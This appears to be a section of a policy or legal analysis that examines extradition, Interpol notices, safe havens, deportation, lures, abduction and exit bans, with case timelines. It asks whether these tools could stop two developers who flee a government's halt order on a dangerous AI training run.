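The United States has already obtained a Red Notice for a sanctions offense that involved neither violence nor theft. Blockworks' *Crypto Insider Stuck in Saudi Arabia Over North Korean Conference* reports that Christopher Emms, a British cryptocurrency entrepreneur, spoke at a blockchain conference in North Korea in 2019. American prosecutors suspected him of organizing the conference with Alejandro Cao de Benós, whom Spain later refused to extradite, and of advising North Korea on using digital currency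 to evade sanctions.

On January 27, 2022, a federal court in New York issued a warrant for Emms on a charge of conspiring to violate the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to Digital Money Box's *Briton Wanted by US for Advising North Korea on Crypto*. The next month, Saudi police arrested him at Riyadh airport on a Red Notice. The Saudis jailed him and later released him on bail, but he could not leave the country. In Detained in Dubai's *US seeks extradition of British national re cryptocurrency conference* (2022), his campaigners accused the United States of harassing blockchain professionals and argued that he was not a "US person" under American sanctions law.

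Saudi Arabia rejected the American request after about eight months, according to CryptoSlate's *British citizen who helped North Korea evade US sanctions via crypto arrested*. The two countries have no extradition treaty. Emms went to Russia, and The Record's *US fails in bid to extradite Brit for helping North Korea* quotes him telling reporters that Britain would have handed him over. Russian media later reported that the local Interpol bureau had arrested him in Moscow. He denied it and said he was seeking asylum there, according to CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site. It is unclear whether Interpol ever canceled his notice.

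Interpol published the notice even though the charge depended on sanctions rules. This suggests that Article 83 does not exclude every offense that begins with a breach of a government regulation. Interpol has not explained its reasoning, though, and the UN Security Council had imposed sanctions on North Korea, so Interpol could treat the charge against Emms as part of an international effort rather than a purely American policy. The executive's lawyers would point out that no such consensus supported A's halt order.

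### How often Interpol refuses

Interpol issued 15,548 Red Notices in 2024, the highest annual total on record, according to Red Notice Monitor. It also refused or canceled 2,462 notices and diffusions, up from 1,598 in 2023. Dividing the second 2024 figure by the first would not give a refusal rate, because the second includes diffusions.

According to Nyman Gibson Miralis, Interpol based 194 of the 2,462 refusals and cancellations on Article 3 and 111 on Article 2, the human-rights rule. The rest were for other reasons, such as failure to meet the publication criteria or a lack of cooperation from the requesting country. The figures exclude decisions by the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files.

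From 2017 to 2021, Interpol refused or canceled an average of about 1,200 requests a year out of 26,980 notices and diffusions, according to Kingsley Napley's *New INTERPOL data offers some hope of protection against Red Notice abuse* (2022). That number has since roughly doubled. Stricter political review does not seem to explain the increase. Interpol refused or canceled 483 requests on human-rights or neutrality grounds in 2021, according to Euronews (2023), compared with 305 in 2024.

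A request over a halt order is probably much more likely than average to be refused under Article 3, because it would almost certainly raise a question of neutrality. Many requests concern crimes such as murder and fraud, which usually don't. These numbers therefore don't show that A should worry more about Article 83 than about Article 3.

### What a notice does without surrender

A notice can seriously harm a person even if no country surrenders them. Zivla (2026) lists arrests at borders, travel restrictions, visa refusals and banking problems. Igor Pestrikov, a Russian businessman, fled his country after refusing to sell metal products to buyers the government had chosen. JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* (2026) reports that he spent two years under a red diffusion, unable to rent an apartment and with his bank accounts frozen. The commission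 eventually removed his case after he argued that it was politically motivated.

Travel can lead to arrest in a country that has no stake in the dispute. In 2021, French police arrested a businessman on a red notice while China was seeking his return, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). In 2025, Kenyan police detained Yassir Arman, a Sudanese opposition politician, at Nairobi airport on a notice that Sudan had requested. They recognized that the case was political and released him within a day.

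Interpol can also leave a notice in place after an extradition is refused. If B rejects A's request, Interpol tells other members and considers B's reasons, but it does not automatically treat the case as political. The executive might then be safe in B but still face arrest in the next country he visits.

A bank that froze the project's accounts because of a notice could interrupt the training run more effectively than an arrest would, because the two developers need money to pay for their computers. But the notice would have much less effect if country B's banks ignored it and its government supplied the computers.

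## Safe havens, and ways of getting a person back without extradition

A government that supplies computers to the developers is unlikely to extradite them, whatever its courts decide. A can draft its charges to avoid some of the legal grounds for refusal, but that will not help if the other government wants the model. A would then have to get the executive and the engineer back some other way, or stop them before they leave.

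### Refusal outside the courtroom

B may have no extradition treaty with A. The United States has more than a hundred such treaties, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, though the figure depends partly on how one counts old treaties that new states inherited, such as the one Britain signed in 1931 that Singapore still relies on. WTOP (2024), a Washington radio station, lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Vatican City and Samoa among the countries that have no treaty with the United States. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have none either, and for AI developers they may matter just as much because both are building large data centers.

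Other countries have a treaty and ignore it. Cuba signed one with the United States in 1904, yet it sheltered Assata Shakur from the 1980s until her death in 2025. A New Jersey jury had convicted her of murdering a state trooper.

In most countries a minister can also refuse a request that judges have approved, but can't grant one they have rejected. Spain's extradition law lets the government refuse an approved request on grounds of reciprocity, security, public order or Spain's other essential interests. A government that wanted to keep a valuable AI team could probably cite essential interests.

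British ministers once had similar freedom. In 2000 the home secretary, Jack Straw, let Augusto Pinochet go home to Chile because doctors had found the former dictator unfit for trial, although a magistrate had approved his extradition to Spain on torture charges. Parliament has since removed most of that discretion, so a developer with friends in government would be safer from extradition in Spain than in Britain.

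### What a haven gains and risks

If B refuses A's request, it could gain an experienced team and perhaps a partly trained model that cost A's investors a great deal. The team might attract investment, and B's army might want what it builds. If A and B are rivals, B also benefits from A's loss. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age (*China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*) that China had done a "very good job" of bringing AI talent home.

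Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, warn in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that if the United States alone banned new data centers, American companies could build them in countries such as the UAE or China. They want an international agreement against superintelligence, backed by escalating penalties such as export controls and sanctions on countries that break it. They do not list sheltering fugitives as a breach, but a government could easily add it.

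B also has reason to turn the developers away. If A stopped the run because the model might be dangerous, B's citizens would live closest to it. B's government might still accept the danger, or it might let the team stay but put government officials in charge of the run.

Chips give the United States more leverage than its treaties do. American companies design most of the advanced chips used for AI, and the UAE has needed American export licenses to buy them. If the UAE sheltered two fugitives and their training run, it could lose access to chips for all its other projects. American officials also check where the hardware goes, and in June 2025 they inspected servers at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*.

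This leverage is weaker against China, where Alibaba and Huawei design their own AI chips. Russia would probably be glad to antagonize Washington, but it has far fewer chips to offer. If A is the United States, China is therefore the haven it should worry about most, provided China wants these particular people.

Singapore has tried to stay on good terms with both powers. It does not enforce export controls that another country has imposed alone, but it expects companies in Singapore to take them into account, according to AsiaOne's *Alice Huang, tied to Nvidia CEO, was barred from re-entering Singapore* (2026). That suggests it would not enforce a halt order issued by A alone. But China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026) reports that Chee Hong Tat, Singapore's national development minister, said a technology company's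 home government decides whether the company may relocate to Singapore. On that view, Singapore might not welcome a company that had left A in defiance of an order.

### Edward Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden was in Hong Kong, which had an extradition agreement with the United States. American prosecutors had charged him with theft and two Espionage Act offenses, and the US government asked Hong Kong to arrest him provisionally. He flew to Moscow on June 23.

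Hong Kong never refused the request. Its government said in a statement that day that the American documents did not fully comply with local law and that it had asked for more information. Until it had that information, it said, it had "no legal basis" to stop Snowden from leaving (WBUR, 2013). Officials later complained that the papers lacked his passport number and were inconsistent about his middle name. The Christian Science Monitor's *On a technicality, Hong Kong and China extradite themselves from Snowden* reports strong suspicions in the city that the authorities had deliberately given him time to get out. Whether or not they had, B could do so by repeatedly asking A for clarification until the executive had left.

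The United States had also revoked Snowden's passport. An American official told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the South China Morning Post, that this happened before he left Hong Kong, so the revocation did not stop him from leaving. The official acknowledged that another country could overlook a revoked passport if someone senior enough ordered it.

In Moscow the revocation had more effect. Bolivia, Nicaragua and Venezuela offered Snowden sanctuary, but there were no direct commercial flights to any of them, VOA reported. At least nine other countries responded coolly to his asylum requests, according to the ABA Journal. The United States offered him a travel document for a single trip home. A Justice Department spokeswoman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Snowden still seeks asylum offer; U.S. ‘ready to take him back’* (2013) that he was "not marooned". After he had spent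 more than five weeks in the airport's transit area, Russia granted him asylum and gave him the papers he needed to leave the airport. Washington had no advance notice, according to *U.S. 'disappointed' Russia grants Snowden asylum*.

Snowden has blamed the State Department for trapping him in Russia, an answer that Secretary of State John Kerry called "dumb". Business Insider's *Edward Snowden Says The US Stranded Him In Russia* disputes his account, pointing out that he already had no valid travel documents when he landed and that Julian Assange had told him to go to Russia and stay there. The first point only corrects the timing, since his passport was invalid because the US had revoked it. The second weakens his account more, because it suggests that he might have stayed in Russia anyway.

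Revoking a passport tends to keep a person where they are. That helps if the local police are willing to arrest them, but it may have kept Snowden in Russia, one of the countries least likely to return him. Revocation would do little against the two developers, because the executive has a second passport from B that A can't cancel, and the engineer never had one from A.

### Deportation

States can remove foreigners who have no right to stay. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that immigration law sometimes serves as an alternative to extradition. This route appeals to A because an immigration official does not have to consider dual criminality or the political-offense exception.

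In June 2020, police in Dubai arrested Ramon Abbas, a Nigerian who showed off his wealth on Instagram under the name Hushpuppi. The UAE soon expelled him to the United States, although the two countries have no extradition treaty. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, and in 2022 a judge in Los Angeles sentenced him to more than 11 years in prison. A developer who chose Dubai because of the missing treaty could be expelled the same way, unless the Emirati government wanted him there.

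The main legal objection is that deportation can be extradition in disguise, and courts have disagreed about how closely to examine such deportations. Robert Soblen, who had been convicted in the United States of spying for the Soviet Union, jumped bail in 1962 and ended up in a London hospital. Britain could not extradite him for espionage, so the home secretary ordered his deportation to the United States, and the Court of Appeal allowed it. Lord Denning said that a minister could not use deportation merely to satisfy a foreign request, but could deport someone whose presence he genuinely thought was bad for the country, even if that sent the person to the country that had asked for him. Soblen died of an overdose before he could be deported.

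The European Court of Human Rights was stricter in *Bozano v. France* (1986). A French court had refused to extradite Lorenzo Bozano to Italy, where he had been tried in his absence for murder. Police later seized him at night, drove him to the Swiss border and handed him to the Swiss police, and Switzerland extradited him to Italy. The European Court found that this was a disguised extradition that violated his right to liberty.

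B cannot ordinarily deport its own citizens, so deportation would fail as long as the two stayed there. If a third country caught the engineer working without a visa, it would normally deport her to B. For A to get her, the third country would have to deliberately send her there instead, as the UAE sent Abbas to the United States rather than Nigeria, and her lawyers could argue that this was a disguised extradition. A colleague with only A's passport would be much easier to deport to A.

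### Arrest on arrival

If a wanted person enters the country seeking him, its police can arrest him without extradition. On August 24, 2024, French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, when his private jet landed near Paris. He lived in Dubai and had both French and Emirati citizenship. The UAE does not extradite its citizens, so France might never have obtained him through an extradition request.

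Investigating judges placed Durov under formal investigation for complicity in crimes allegedly committed through Telegram, and for failing to give the authorities information they demanded. He denied wrongdoing. The judges released him on bail of 5 million euros but forbade him to leave France. They let him visit Dubai in March 2025 and later lifted the travel restrictions. In September 2024, Telegram announced that it would respond to valid legal requests by giving the authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules. The arrest seems to have influenced the company long before any trial.

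A could hope for a similar effect from arresting the executive. But Telegram needed Durov's approval to change its policy, whereas a training run can continue without the executive as long as the engineer has the passwords and someone pays the bills.

Arrest on arrival raises few legal objections, because a state has undoubted authority to enforce its criminal law on its own territory. The person can still argue that the law did not apply to what he did abroad. The practical difficulty is getting him to enter the country. Prosecutors sometimes keep an indictment secret so that the suspect will travel, but two developers who left the country to defy a public halt order would already expect charges.

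A could also wait for the developers to visit a third country whose law favors its case, as the United States did with Romano Pisciotti, but that country would then have to extradite them.

### Luring a suspect across a border

Police sometimes give a suspect a reason to travel. In 2000, the FBI set up a fake computer-security company called Invita in Seattle and invited two Russian hackers, Vasily Gorshkov and Alexey Ivanov, to job interviews. Agents watched them demonstrate their skills and recorded their passwords, then arrested them and copied evidence from their computers in Russia. American judges sentenced Gorshkov to three years in prison and Ivanov to four. Russia's security service accused one of the FBI agents of hacking.

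A fake job offer could also work on an AI engineer, and a meeting with a fake investor might work on the executive. The main limit is suspicion, since both would know that A wanted them, and a single warning from B's government could keep them at home.

Courts have mostly tolerated the use of deception to lure suspects abroad. In *R v. Latif* (1996), the House of Lords refused to stop the trial of a heroin dealer whom an informer had persuaded to travel from Pakistan to England. In 2003, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court distinguished deception from force when it approved the extradition to the United States of Mohammed al-Moayad, a Yemeni sheikh whom an American informant had lured to Frankfurt with talk of a large donation.

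The strongest practical objection to a lure is that it may offend the country the person leaves. American prosecutors must consult the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs before attempting one, because some countries regard lures as violations of their sovereignty and some refuse to extradite people who were lured into their territory. If A lured the engineer out of B, it could expect less help from B with its next request.

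### Abduction

In 1990, Mexicans working for the US Drug Enforcement Administration seized Humberto Alvarez-Machain, a doctor, at his office in Guadalajara and flew him to Texas. American prosecutors believed that he had kept a DEA agent alive so that drug traffickers could continue torturing him. Mexico protested, and lower courts ordered Alvarez-Machain's return, ruling that the abduction violated the extradition treaty.

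The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three in *United States v. Alvarez-Machain* (1992). The majority found nothing in the treaty that expressly prohibited abduction, so it applied the rule from *Ker v. Illinois* (1886) that a court can try a defendant regardless of how he came before it. The dissenters thought the treaty's detailed conditions for surrender made no sense if either side could ignore them and use force. The trial judge later acquitted Alvarez-Machain for lack of evidence.

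The House of Lords took the opposite approach a year later in *R v. Horseferry Road Magistrates' Court, ex parte Bennett* (1993). Paul Bennett, a New Zealander, was wanted in England for allegedly obtaining a helicopter by fraud. He said that South African police, working with the English police, had put him on a plane to London on the pretense of deporting him to New Zealand. The Lords held that if British authorities had knowingly bypassed extradition procedures in this way, the court could refuse to try him, even if the trial would be fair. They did not want the prosecution to benefit from its own side's abuse of the law.

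If A is the United States, an engineer whom its agents kidnapped in B would probably still face trial, but if A is Britain, its judges would probably stop the case. International law supports the British approach, because agents who seize someone on another state's territory without its consent violate its sovereignty. They may also commit crimes there. Italian courts convicted more than 20 Americans in their absence over the CIA's 2003 abduction of an Egyptian cleric in Milan.

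Abduction is still possible. In January 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges. But an operation against AI developers in China or Russia could start a war, and one in a friendly country would damage the cooperation that A needs for ordinary requests. The team's remaining members could also keep the run going unless A's agents stopped the computers.

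### Coming back by agreement

Some people return because their lawyers have negotiated terms. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged the three founders of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, Arthur Hayes, Benjamin Delo and Samuel Reed, with failing to maintain controls against money laundering. Police arrested Reed in Massachusetts. Delo flew from Britain to surrender in New York the following March, and Hayes, who had been living in Singapore, surrendered in Hawaii in April. All three pleaded guilty in 2022, agreed to pay $10 million each and received probation, which for Hayes began with six months of home detention. President Trump pardoned them in 2025.

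Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the larger exchange Binance, lived in the UAE and could have stayed there. In November 2023 he flew to Seattle and pleaded guilty to a similar charge. He agreed to pay $50 million, and Binance agreed to more than $4 billion. Prosecutors asked for three years in prison, but the judge gave him four months. Trump pardoned him too, in October 2025.

These men had a lot to lose by staying away. They owned large stakes in companies that needed banks, licenses and customers, all of which are harder to keep when the founder is wanted by the American police. They could also pay large fines and expect short sentences in return. An AI executive who owned shares in his old company and hoped to raise more money would have similar reasons to negotiate.

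The engineer has fewer reasons to return. Her main asset is her skill, which she can sell in B, and she may not care whether New York banks will deal with her. She also has less to offer A, except testimony against the executive. If she continued the run out of conviction, a plea bargain would require her to give up the work she left to continue. She might be more willing to return if A offered her immunity in exchange for stopping the run immediately, particularly if she had family in A.

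One advantage of negotiating instead of requesting extradition is that A can demand that the developers stop training before anyone travels. The executive's lawyers could respond by offering to pause the run in exchange for lighter charges. A would then have to decide how much leniency to give someone whose bargaining power came from breaking the law, and other developers would see how lenient it was.

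A person who returns voluntarily also gives up the protection of the speciality rule, so any limit on further charges would have to be in the executive's agreement. American plea agreements often bind only the prosecutors' office that signs them, and judges can depart from what the parties recommend. Zhao had expected to await sentencing at home in the UAE, but the judge in Seattle made him stay in the United States.

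### Keeping people from leaving

Most of these methods would be unnecessary if A stopped the executive and the engineer at the airport. In the United States, the usual tool is bail, where a judge can make release depend on handing over passports, wearing an electronic tag or paying a large bond. Carlos Ghosn's escape from Japan shows that bail conditions can fail against someone with money and helpers. Bail also requires an arrest, which normally requires a crime, and neither developer has committed one in the hours between receiving a halt order and breaking it.

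The State Department can revoke the passport of someone wanted on a federal felony warrant. It can also do this before any charge if it thinks the person's activities abroad would seriously damage national security. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the revocation of the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was campaigning to expose the agency's people abroad. The government could cite that case against an executive who planned to take a dangerous model overseas, though Agee had already announced his campaign and carried out part of it.

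Because the engineer is a foreigner, an old American regulation may fit her better. It lets border officers temporarily stop a foreigner from leaving if an enemy could use that person's technical knowledge against American defenses. The government used rules of this kind in 1950 against Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, after accusing him of Communist ties. It kept him in the country for five years, then let him go during talks over American prisoners in China. He later led China's missile program. The delay may have made his knowledge less current, but it gave him good reason to resent the United States.

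Singapore can hold a person's passport during an investigation, before any charge. Its police impounded the passport of Megaspeed's former chief executive in June 2025, on the day of the American inspection, because she did not live there and they wanted her to remain available. They returned it the following February after finding insufficient evidence of the main suspected offenses, and she left the same day. The police are still investigating six other people but cannot take their passports, because none of them has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

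### China's exit bans

China has gone furthest in restricting travel by AI developers. Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and core team from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion. In March 2026, China's economic planning agency summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign-investment rules and told them they could not leave the country, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*. Nobody had charged them with a crime. Fortune (2026) notes that Beijing routinely imposes such bans on people who might face investigation.

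On April 27 the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo the sale, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. By August the government was planning to lift the travel ban as the separation from Meta went ahead, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*, a Portuguese report that cites the Financial Times. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* reports that Xiao was back in Singapore by September 28 and that both men are now free to travel.

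China got two people back from Singapore without an extradition request and kept them until the company's owners were doing what China wanted. This worked partly because the founders attended the meeting. They may not have expected the ban, and Manus's remaining affiliates in China gave them a reason to cooperate. Developers who had openly defied a halt order would be less likely to attend such a meeting.

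The government has also restricted people before they try to leave. In May, Bloomberg reported that AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country as well as their seniority, according to the version of the report in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. By late September the requirement covered the spouses and children of some executives, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which also draws on Bloomberg. Relatives who stay behind give a developer abroad a strong reason to return.

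Rules that took effect on September 15 provide a clearer legal basis for some of this. Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), in the translation published by the newsletter Sinocism, lets government departments bar a Chinese citizen from leaving if he breaks export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The departments must normally give him written reasons and tell him how to challenge the decision, but they can skip the notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. The regulation sets no maximum length for this kind of ban.

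Song and Guan, two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read Article 4 as requiring an actual violation, so officials could not ban someone merely because of his job or employer. The approval system Bloomberg describes seems to restrict people on almost exactly those grounds, which suggests it has some other basis or operates informally. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warns in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials can define security violations vaguely and easily change the definition.

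The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A state may restrict that right by law if the restriction is necessary for a purpose such as national security. The covenant binds the United States and most of Europe, but China has signed it without ratifying it. The European Court of Human Rights applies a similar rule. In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), a former aerospace employee wanted to visit his sick father in Germany, and Russia refused him a passport because he had once had access to state secrets. The court found a violation because the authorities had not shown why keeping him in Russia was still necessary.

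A European government could probably justify holding the passports of a few named developers for a month after a halt order, if a judge could review each case. A permanent travel ban on everyone who knows how to train a large model would be very hard to defend. Even the one-month ban would need a law already in force on the day of the order, because the executive and the engineer could be in B by the next morning.

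## How long extradition takes, and whether it could stop a training run

Once the executive and the engineer are in B, extradition can stop their training run only if it finishes before the run does. Ten thousand chips, at the speed assumed earlier for the Sanders bill's threshold, perform 10^25 operations in about 29 days. A thousand chips, which two fugitives could rent more easily, take about nine and a half months. Extraditions have taken from a few weeks to more than 14 years.

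### Twelve cases

The United States made all the requests in this table except the one for the Taylors, which came from Japan. The last column shows the number of months from arrest to outcome. For Joseph El-Khouri, it shows the months from indictment because the date of his arrest is unclear.

| Person | Found in | Charged | Arrested | Outcome | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Hill | Portugal | Apr 2024 | Apr 2024 | Surrendered by July 2024, uncontested | 2.5 |
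| Artem Uss | Italy | Oct 2022 | Oct 2022 | Escaped, Mar 2023 | 5 |
| Michael and Peter Taylor | United States | Jan 2020 | May 2020 | Surrendered, Mar 2021 | 9 |
| Xu Zewei | Italy | July 2025 | July 2025 | Surrendered, Apr 2026 | 10 |
| Arthur Petrov | Cyprus | Aug 2023 | Aug 2023 | Surrendered, Aug 2024 | 11 |
| Do Kwon | Montenegro | Mar 2023 | Mar 2023 | Surrendered, Dec 2024 | 21 |
| Wang Yunhe | Singapore | May 2023 | May 2024 | Still contesting, Aug 2026 | 26 so far |
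| Meng Wanzhou | Canada | Aug 2018 | Dec 2018 | Went home after a deal, Sept 2021 | 34 |
| Mike Lynch | Britain | Nov 2018 | Feb 2020 | Surrendered, May 2023 | 39 |
| Julian Assange | Britain | Mar 2018 | Apr 2019 | Left after a plea deal, June 2024 | 62 |
| Joseph El-Khouri | Britain | Sept 2019 | Unclear | Extradition quashed, Feb 2025 | 65 from charge |
| Kim Dotcom | New Zealand | Jan 2012 | Jan 2012 | Still contesting, Oct 2026 | 177 so far |

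(For Hill, Uss, Xu, Petrov and Kwon, the date of charge is when the charges became public. Prosecutors often keep an indictment sealed until the arrest.)

Hill is the closest of these to the engineer. He was the chief technology officer of Samourai Wallet, a phone app that mixed users' bitcoin payments so that nobody could trace them. IRS's *Founders and CEO of cryptocurrency mixing service arrested and charged* (2024) alleges that he and the chief executive, Keonne Rodriguez, laundered more than $100 million of criminal money. Police arrested Hill in Lisbon, where he lived, on April 24, 2024. He didn't contest extradition, though he had arguments he could have tried in Portugal. A court in New York arraigned him on July 9, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Samourai Developer and Bitcoin Privacy Activist Appears In Court* (2024). L33tz (2024), in *Where Is TDev*, quotes his lawyers on the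 "novelty and aggressiveness of the charges". They said he would contest the charges at trial, but he pleaded guilty in 2025. That November he received four years in prison, according to IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025).

Dotcom, by contrast, has fought extradition since police raided his Auckland mansion in January 2012. He founded Megaupload, a file-sharing website that American prosecutors say cost film studios and record companies more than $500 million. New Zealand's Court of Appeal ruled against him on July 1, 2026, and The Straits Times' *Megaupload founder Kim Dotcom loses latest appeal against extradition to US* reports that he had one possible appeal left, to the Supreme Court. In October he was still in New Zealand and had never stood trial.

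### Official averages

Famous extradition cases tend to take longer than usual. They become famous partly because they last for years, which tends to happen when the person can pay for appeals. Cases in which the person agrees to extradition after three weeks rarely make the news.

The best official averages cover surrenders between EU countries under the European arrest warrant. According to the European Commission, the procedure in 2024 took an average of 24 days from arrest when the person consented to surrender and about 58 days when they did not. More than half of the people surrendered in 2023 had consented.

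Those averages hide large differences between countries. The European Commission's *Statistics on the practical operation of the European arrest warrant* (2025) gives 2023 averages for people who did not consent to surrender, ranging from 20 days in Romania to 160 in Ireland. Ireland's average had been 309 days the year before. The Irish authorities attributed the delays to people absconding, judges referring questions to the EU Court of Justice, and cases waiting on appeals in similar ones. A first case about a halt order could easily face the last two kinds of delay.

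The European averages apply only if A and B both belong to the EU. Official averages for American requests are harder to find, but some recent, little-publicized export-control cases give a rough idea. Bulgarian police arrested Sergey Ivin in October 2025, and Duane Morris' *Extradition To Face US Sanctions Charges* (2026) shows that he had left for the United States by April 9, so his case took six months at most. Sweden arrested Alexander Suvorov in December 2025 and surrendered him about ten months later, on October 15, 2026, according to Duane Morris' *Sweden*. Andrey Shevlyakov's case in Estonia took 29 months. Together with Petrov's 11 months, these cases suggest that a successful American request often takes about a year when the person resists.

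That estimate leaves out the requests that failed. Even inside the EU, where judges are supposed to trust each other's warrants, only 58% of arrests in 2023 ended in surrender. The European Commission counted 1,054 refusals, and in 408 of them the country holding the person took over the sentence instead. Only 54 refusals rested on a lack of dual criminality, but that is because most warrants concern crimes that every member state punishes, such as theft and drug dealing.

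### Where the time goes

The delay often begins before anyone is in custody. A Texas court indicted Wang Yunhe, a Chinese citizen accused of infecting millions of home computers, a year before police in Singapore arrested him. Lynch remained free for 14 months after his indictment. If developers defied a halt order, A could shorten this stage by drafting an indictment in advance and requesting provisional arrest on the day it learns where they are.

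Courts usually account for most of the remaining time. Petrov spent almost 11 months in Cypriot custody before the justice minister signed the extradition order on July 18, 2024, according to the US Department of Justice, and he was in New York the following month. Xu Zewei, a Chinese citizen accused of hacking American universities to steal COVID-19 research, waited nine months in Italy for a final court ruling. The ruling, the government's decision and the flight all came in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Italy Decides to Extradite Chinese Man US Wants for Hacking* (2026). China objected publicly, as The Record's *Italy extradites alleged Chinese state hacker to US* notes, but that does not seem to have slowed Italy.

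Appeals can lengthen an extradition from one year to five. El-Khouri had his first extradition hearing in January 2021, 16 months after the indictment. The High Court dismissed his appeal in July 2023. The UK Supreme Court heard the case in October and November 2024 and ruled in February 2025, four years after the first hearing. Its decision depended on the meaning of a few lines in a statute. The executive and the engineer would raise several untested questions, including whether a court should treat A's order as if B had issued it, and a supreme court might well agree to hear one of them.

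The minister's decision can lead to a second round of appeals. New Zealand's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Dotcom was eligible for extradition, but the justice minister did not order it until 2024. Dotcom then challenged the order and the police commissioner's refusal to prosecute him in New Zealand instead. Bug's *Kim Dotcom nakon 14 godina pravne borbe* reports that the High Court rejected both challenges in September 2025. The Court of Appeal agreed with the High Court in July 2026, and held that a likely American sentence of at least 30 years was not shockingly severe by New Zealand's standards.

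People can also slow an extradition case with disputes over other matters. In February 2025, Wang asked a magistrate to rule that police had unlawfully seized 12 of his belongings, including a laptop and some bank cards. He lost and took the matter to Singapore's highest court, which dismissed his appeal in July 2026, explaining that the magistrate had never had the power to hear the application, according to The Straits Times' *Cybercrime suspect fails in appeal to challenge police’s seizure of his belongings*. After more than two years in custody, he was still waiting for the hearing on whether Singapore could extradite him.

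Extradition can also take longer if a second country requests the same person. Do Kwon, a South Korean, founded Terraform Labs, whose cryptocurrencies lost about $40 billion in value when they collapsed in May 2022. Police in Montenegro caught him with a forged passport in March 2023, and both the United States and South Korea requested his extradition. Montenegrin courts ordered him sent first to one country and then to the other, until the Supreme Court left the choice to the justice minister. Montenegro sent him to New York on the last day of 2024, about 21 months after his arrest. A competing request for the engineer, like Russia's for Sergei Cherkasov, could therefore delay her surrender to A even if it eventually failed.

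Consent shortens a case more than anything else, because it removes the hearing, the appeals and usually most of the minister's work. Singapore changed its law in 2022 to let people consent to extradition, which The Straits Times says was meant to save public money and prevent unnecessary detention. Legal deadlines also help, but less. EU judges have 60 days from arrest to decide a contested case, or 90 in exceptional cases, but in 2023 states reported 258 cases that took longer than 90 days. In Britain the home secretary has two months to decide after a judge sends her the case, but courts can extend this, and in Lynch's case the decision took six months.

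A could encourage people to consent to extradition by offering bail or promising not to add charges. The American government had agreed to Hill's release on bail before his first appearance in New York. Although it wanted him to live in Brooklyn, he was allowed to go home to Lisbon on a $3 million bond, according to No BS Bitcoin's *TDev Permitted to Live in Portugal as DoJ vs Samourai Case Proceeds* (2024). But a developer who wants to finish a training run has a reason to resist that Hill did not have, because her colleagues can keep working while she contests extradition.

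### Bail and flight

Between arrest and surrender, a court has to decide whether to keep the person in prison. If the process takes years, judges are reluctant to detain someone who may turn out not to be extraditable. Meng, Lynch, El-Khouri and Dotcom all got bail.

Suspects can flee while awaiting extradition, as Artem Uss did. American prosecutors accused Uss, the son of a Russian regional governor, of smuggling military technology to Russia and evading sanctions on Venezuelan oil. Italian police arrested him at a Milan airport in October 2022. That December, an Italian court moved him to house arrest with an electronic tag, although the United States had warned Italy that he might flee. Judges in Milan approved his extradition on March 21, 2023. He escaped the next day with help from a criminal gang and soon turned up in Russia. The United States later offered up to $7 million for information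 leading to his arrest.

The timing was probably not a coincidence. A person on bail has a reason to stay while he expects to win, and loses that reason when the judges rule against him. If B's courts approve surrender, A should ask them to take the executive back into custody the same day.

Bail also affects whether an arrest stops any work. A judge can forbid the engineer to use the internet, but only if A's lawyers explain why it matters, and it is hard to check that she obeys, because she could restart a job from a borrowed phone. Dotcom launched a new file-storage company, Mega, exactly one year after the raid, while he was on bail. The business was legal and nobody had ordered him not to start it, but the launch shows how much a person can do while a court considers an extradition request.

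### What an arrest interrupts

Extradition law is designed to bring people to trial, but a government worried about a training run may find it more urgent to stop the work. An arrest can do that long before the developer is surrendered, or even if the surrender never happens.

Megaupload is the clearest example. The United States shut down the service but has still not obtained the extradition of its founder, Kim Dotcom. George News, whose editor is a friend of Dotcom's and writes as his advocate, reports in *Why the Case Against Kim Dotcom Should Be Reconsidered* (2026) that the site "went dark overnight" on the day of the raid. It never came back in its old form.

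Samourai Wallet also stopped on the day of the arrests, two and a half months before Hill reached New York. Authorities in Iceland helped seize its servers and web address, and Google removed the app from its American app store in response to a warrant. The arrests alone might not have stopped the service, because software on a central server like Samourai's can keep running for some time after its developers go to jail.

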